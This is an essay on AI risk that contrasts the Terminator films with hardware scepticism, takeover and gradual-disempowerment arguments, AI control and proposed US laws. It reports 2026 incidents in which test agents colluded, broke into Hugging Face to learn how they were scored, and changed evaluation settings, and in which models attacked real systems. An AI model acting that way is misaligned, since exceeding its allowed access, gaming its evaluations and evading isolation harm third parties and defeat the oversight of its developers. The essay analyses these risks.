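The estimates of the brain's computing power are a problem for the film too. The fastest real supercomputer of 1997 performed about 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain and a billionth of Dettmers's figure. The film avoids this problem through time travel, since Cyberdyne copies its processor from a machine built decades later. A hardware sceptic could argue that Skynet's designers had no other way to get a powerful enough chip.

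The length of the war suggests that Skynet's growth soon stopped. Even one doubling a year from 1997 to 2029 would have made it about four billion times more capable, and a human army could hardly have beaten it. One possible explanation, not given in the films, is that the nuclear war destroyed most of the economy that supplied chip factories with the electricity, rare materials and thousands of skilled workers they need. A real AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to wait to attack until robots could keep its computers running.

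### Autonomous weapons

The nearest real counterpart to the Terminator is a weapon that finds, selects and attacks human targets without human supervision. Such weapons were already available in 2021, according to BBC Radio 4's *AI in warfare*, a summary of a lecture by Russell. Some people argue that they will reduce civilian casualties, while others believe they could kill on a scale not seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the lecture, Russell called for a system of global control.

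Autonomous weapons do not need superintelligence, or even human-level AI. A drone that can fly to an area, recognise a person and fire may be much less intelligent than a soldier. Unlike Skynet, which disobeys the people who built it, such a weapon could carry out a massacre on a government's orders. The hardware objections to a singularity do not rule this out, because the weapon needs far less computing power than a human mind is estimated to require.

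In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum". Kellman and Bahr explain this as the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules.

Some systems now in use are not fully autonomous. Israel's Gospel suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender helps narrow down lists of possible targets, including people. An intelligence officer who used the systems told the Associated Press that Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says its analysts, together with senior officers, examine the targets independently. This keeps people in the decision, but its value as a safeguard depends on how much time and attention they give to each case.

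Pressure to act quickly could remove even that safeguard. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* reports an interview in which Cameron worried about combining AI with weapons, including nuclear counterstrike systems. He argued that decisions in war have to be made so fast that only a superintelligence could process them. A country might therefore hand over control for fear of losing to an enemy with faster machines. The second film shows a slower route to the same result. Its crewless bombers perform so well that removing people from strategic decisions looks like the sensible next step.

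### Kurzweil's hopeful picture

People sometimes combine Kurzweil's forecast with Skynet. The philosopher Don Howard, criticising Elon Musk's warnings, summarised the fear behind them as the fear that Kurzweil's singularity will arrive and superintelligent machines will then treat people as pets, as expendable or as a threat to exterminate. Howard illustrated this with a picture from the second Terminator film. Kurzweil himself expects people to merge with the machines instead of fighting them.

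In *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, an essay for *Time*, Kurzweil objected that films show either a few people fighting for control of "the AI" or the AI fighting humanity for control of the world. He wrote that real AI is in a billion or more hands, not one or two. This is a fair criticism of the films, in which a single system controls a country's weapons. But users do not control how an AI is trained or what goals it acquires. A handful of companies make those decisions for the most capable models, so a fault in one model could affect a very large number of its users at once.

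## Whether AI risk depends on an intelligence explosion

A fault in a widely used AI model could harm many people without any intelligence explosion, but some of the best-known arguments about AI risk require one. Which of those arguments still hold depends on how much the hardware sceptics rule out. A moderate sceptic denies only that AI will quickly surpass the human level in the next few decades, and accepts that it may get there slowly. Dettmers goes much further and expects AI models to stop improving within a year or two.

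| Argument for serious risk | If AI passes the human level slowly | If AI stays near its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| One system seizes control within days or months | Fails | Fails |
| Superintelligence eventually overpowers people | Weakens, because people have longer to prepare | Fails |
| People gradually lose influence to AI | Stands | Weakens |
| People use AI to do harm | Stands | Stands for abilities AI already has |
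| AI agents cause serious accidents | Stands | Stands, though the worst cases are smaller |

An argument that stands in this table could still be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with hardware.

### Sudden takeover

Yudkowsky published a version of the classic argument for AI risk in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book. In this argument, one AI system improves so quickly that within days or months no company, army or rival AI can stop it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk criticizing Bostrom's book, describes the expected result as a system that pursues its own goals by manipulating people, or uses their bodies "as a handy source of raw materials".

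The argument depends on speed because a slower leader would have rivals close behind it. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If its AI goes from the human level to superintelligence in a month, it finishes five months before the rival's AI reaches the human level. If the same rise takes ten years at a steady pace, the rival is 95% of the way there when the leader finishes. Bostrom accepted that a slow rise would make several powerful systems more likely to coexist.

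This argument therefore fails if the hardware sceptics are right about software as well as hardware. They need to be right about both because a software intelligence explosion on existing chips could produce the same lead. Several AI systems might also cooperate against people, but that is a different argument and requires separate reasons to think they would.

### A slow route to superintelligence

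*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states its conclusion in its title. "It" is superintelligence, and the claim applies however long it takes to build. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter covers how AI could beat humanity in a fight, and whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. This second question concerns the time after superintelligence arrives, not the time people need to build it. The book's warning would fail if superintelligence were impossible, as Dettmers argues, but if it were merely delayed until 2100, the problem would only be postponed.

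The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued in 2015 that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2019), she expects developers to keep improving AI until they reach physical limits, which are probably above human intelligence in many respects. She also expects instrumental convergence, meaning that AIs with different goals would seek many of the same resources, such as data centres. An AI could harm people to get those resources without hating them, just as people destroy animals' habitats without hating the animals.

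Decades of slow progress would give engineers time to find and repair faults that already appear in weaker systems. That time would help much less with a system that behaves well only while people can stop it.

### Gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence, with catastrophic results, even if no AI attacks them and no single advance in AI is transformative. Companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, these organisations have less reason to serve those interests. Each replacement makes commercial sense, and a company that refuses to make it may lose business to a competitor.

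AI might take over human work too slowly to alarm anyone. If it took over 3% of the remaining work each year, people would still do 97% of today's work after one year, but only 40% after thirty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines one path to disaster, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. No single system or event causes this disaster, so fixing one dangerous model would not prevent it. Much of the work of preventing it would fall to those who manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met.

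People might keep their power after losing their jobs, for example by voting to tax the owners of AI and share out the money, but they would have to do so while politicians still depended on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If Dettmers is right and progress is about to stop, AI may never be able to replace people in most roles, which would remove much of the danger. But steady improvement would be enough for AI to replace them, so moderate hardware scepticism, which doubts only that progress will accelerate, does not answer the argument.

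### Misuse

Someone who wants to do harm with AI needs only a system good enough for one job, as with the autonomous weapons available by 2021. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the office of US senator Bernie Sanders, argues that because people have used AI to create new viruses, others could use it to develop weapons that might kill tens of millions. This is a large step, since many viruses are harmless to people and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it, but these obstacles have nothing to do with the supply of chips.

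Existing AI abilities would keep getting cheaper even if chip progress stopped. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms alone cut the price of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold a year. At that rate, an AI task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $37 in three years, and many more people could afford it.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because AI agents can carry them out on their own. They think it plausible that better agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders.

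### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR later found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated with one another. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

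The damage was limited. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts, and that researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. But there have been other cases. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an attack by OpenAI agents on a software repository, and Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models hacked into other companies' systems.

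Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mistaking reality for a simulation may not fully explain what they did. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

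These incidents are good evidence for one step in the usual argument for AI risk, the claim that an AI's goals can differ from what people want. The agents did harmful things nobody had asked for because doing so helped them with a task. No intelligence explosion was involved, and the same behavior could happen again without better chips.

People disagree about the lesson. Many AI safety researchers blame a failure to give the agents the right goals, and expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Many cybersecurity professionals blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point, but would put extra money into AI control, which means restricting and monitoring what agents can do even if their goals are wrong. They believe known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, although more capable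 agents will require better ones.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI's incident. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who concentrate on the agents' behaviour will overlook managers' decisions. This is a reasonable concern about blame, but a company can be fully responsible for an agent it does not know how to control.

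The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks the step from such incidents to human extinction "feels very religious". He recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not occur when predicted. The evidence partly supports him, since we can infer little about whether AI could defeat humanity from an attack that reached four accounts. But similar behaviour could do great damage in a hospital or a power grid long before extinction was possible.

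### What an explosion would add

An intelligence explosion would make most of these risks worse. The effects that worry Ord could be large. If AI progress became ten times faster, for example, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

- Safety work falls behind. While a company spends three months checking a model, AI advances by two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate.
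- Jumps between models get larger. A company that releases a model every six months moves ahead by five years' worth of progress each time.
- Leads get wider. A rival that is six months behind now lags by five years' worth of progress, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how an AI might also corrupt its successors, as Ord fears. In OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings. The agents were not building a successor, but developers use evaluations to decide which models to keep, so an agent that altered the results could influence the next model.

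Ord's point about safety is less certain for technical work, because AI might speed up safety research as well, and some tests need little human time. It is more certain for courts, legislatures and schools, which AI researchers cannot make ten times faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought adds that an explosion would bring a bewildering range of other developments, so preparing for it would take more than giving AI the right goals.

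The wider leads partly restore the classic argument. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead might be enough for one company or country to dominate the others, even if superintelligence took years to arrive.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to adapt, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to decide to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They reject a fast takeoff and consider the usual idea of superintelligence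 incoherent. They would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures against superintelligence, because they think such measures would do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Institutions would therefore have many chances to step in, even if AI began to improve itself.

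The break-ins of 2026 count against this claim, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company while they were still being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in September that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity.

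Other evidence from 2026 favours Kapoor and Narayanan, who see it as support for their view that AI develops continuously and gives warning of its dangers. The agents were bad at covering their tracks, and the public learned of their behaviour while they were still far from causing serious harm. The reaction was fierce. If Ord is right about larger jumps, an intelligence explosion would remove this chance to notice dangers early and respond.

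Narayanan also doubts that automation at AI companies will soon lead to an intelligence explosion. In a note on Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads, he warns that handing tasks to AI does not automate a whole process, and that automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. He cites the precedent of programming, where many companies now have AI write almost all their code but deliver software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled suggests that AI has begun to speed up progress at one company, but people still direct the research, as Narayanan expected.

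In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. In his note, he explains that people can stay in control without checking every task as long as they take part at enough points in the process, but they could lose that control if AI handled the entire process of building its successor. Narayanan and Ord therefore worry about much the same event, although Narayanan sees no sign that it is close.

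### Laws about superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part covers what Chalmers calls human-level AI, so the ban could apply without an intelligence explosion or any machine smarter than people. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives a narrower definition, a system that exceeds human ability. Penalties under the bill include up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies support it, but Cappelletti gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled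 Congress.

The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, since the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. A hardware sceptic can also object that Congress would be giving up useful systems to prevent an explosion that available chips cannot support. Supporters can answer that AI systems that do AI research would start an explosion, so a ban that waited for superintelligence would come too late.

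In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. This is close to Narayanan's suggestion that governments regulate a fully automated loop, which he thinks is a better target than superintelligence or the amount of compute. Lawmakers would need to define recursive self-improvement carefully, because Ord uses the term broadly enough to include the help that AI already gives human researchers. Ord also lists milder restrictions, such as a monthly limit on capability gains, or compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels. Both would require an agreed measure of capability, which researchers do not yet have.

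Other bills start from different ideas of the danger:

- A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in federal tests. Officials would assess whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and propose responses that might include nationalisation.
- Rep. Sherman's office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* warns of AI that becomes self-aware and acquires its own ambitions. This is closer to Skynet than to Chalmers's argument.
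- A March 2026 draft from Sanders's office would halt the construction of new AI data centres. It would deliberately create the kind of hardware limit that sceptics expect to arise anyway, but companies could still improve their software on existing chips.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would be useful whether or not the hardware sceptics are right. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators could ask companies how much AI development happens without human review, and would test models' ability to do AI research. The results could give early warning of an intelligence explosion or evidence that one is not coming.

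The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do much less about gradual disempowerment. Once the pause on advanced AI ended, companies could still replace workers one occupation at a time with approved systems, none of which could match people across a broad range of tasks.
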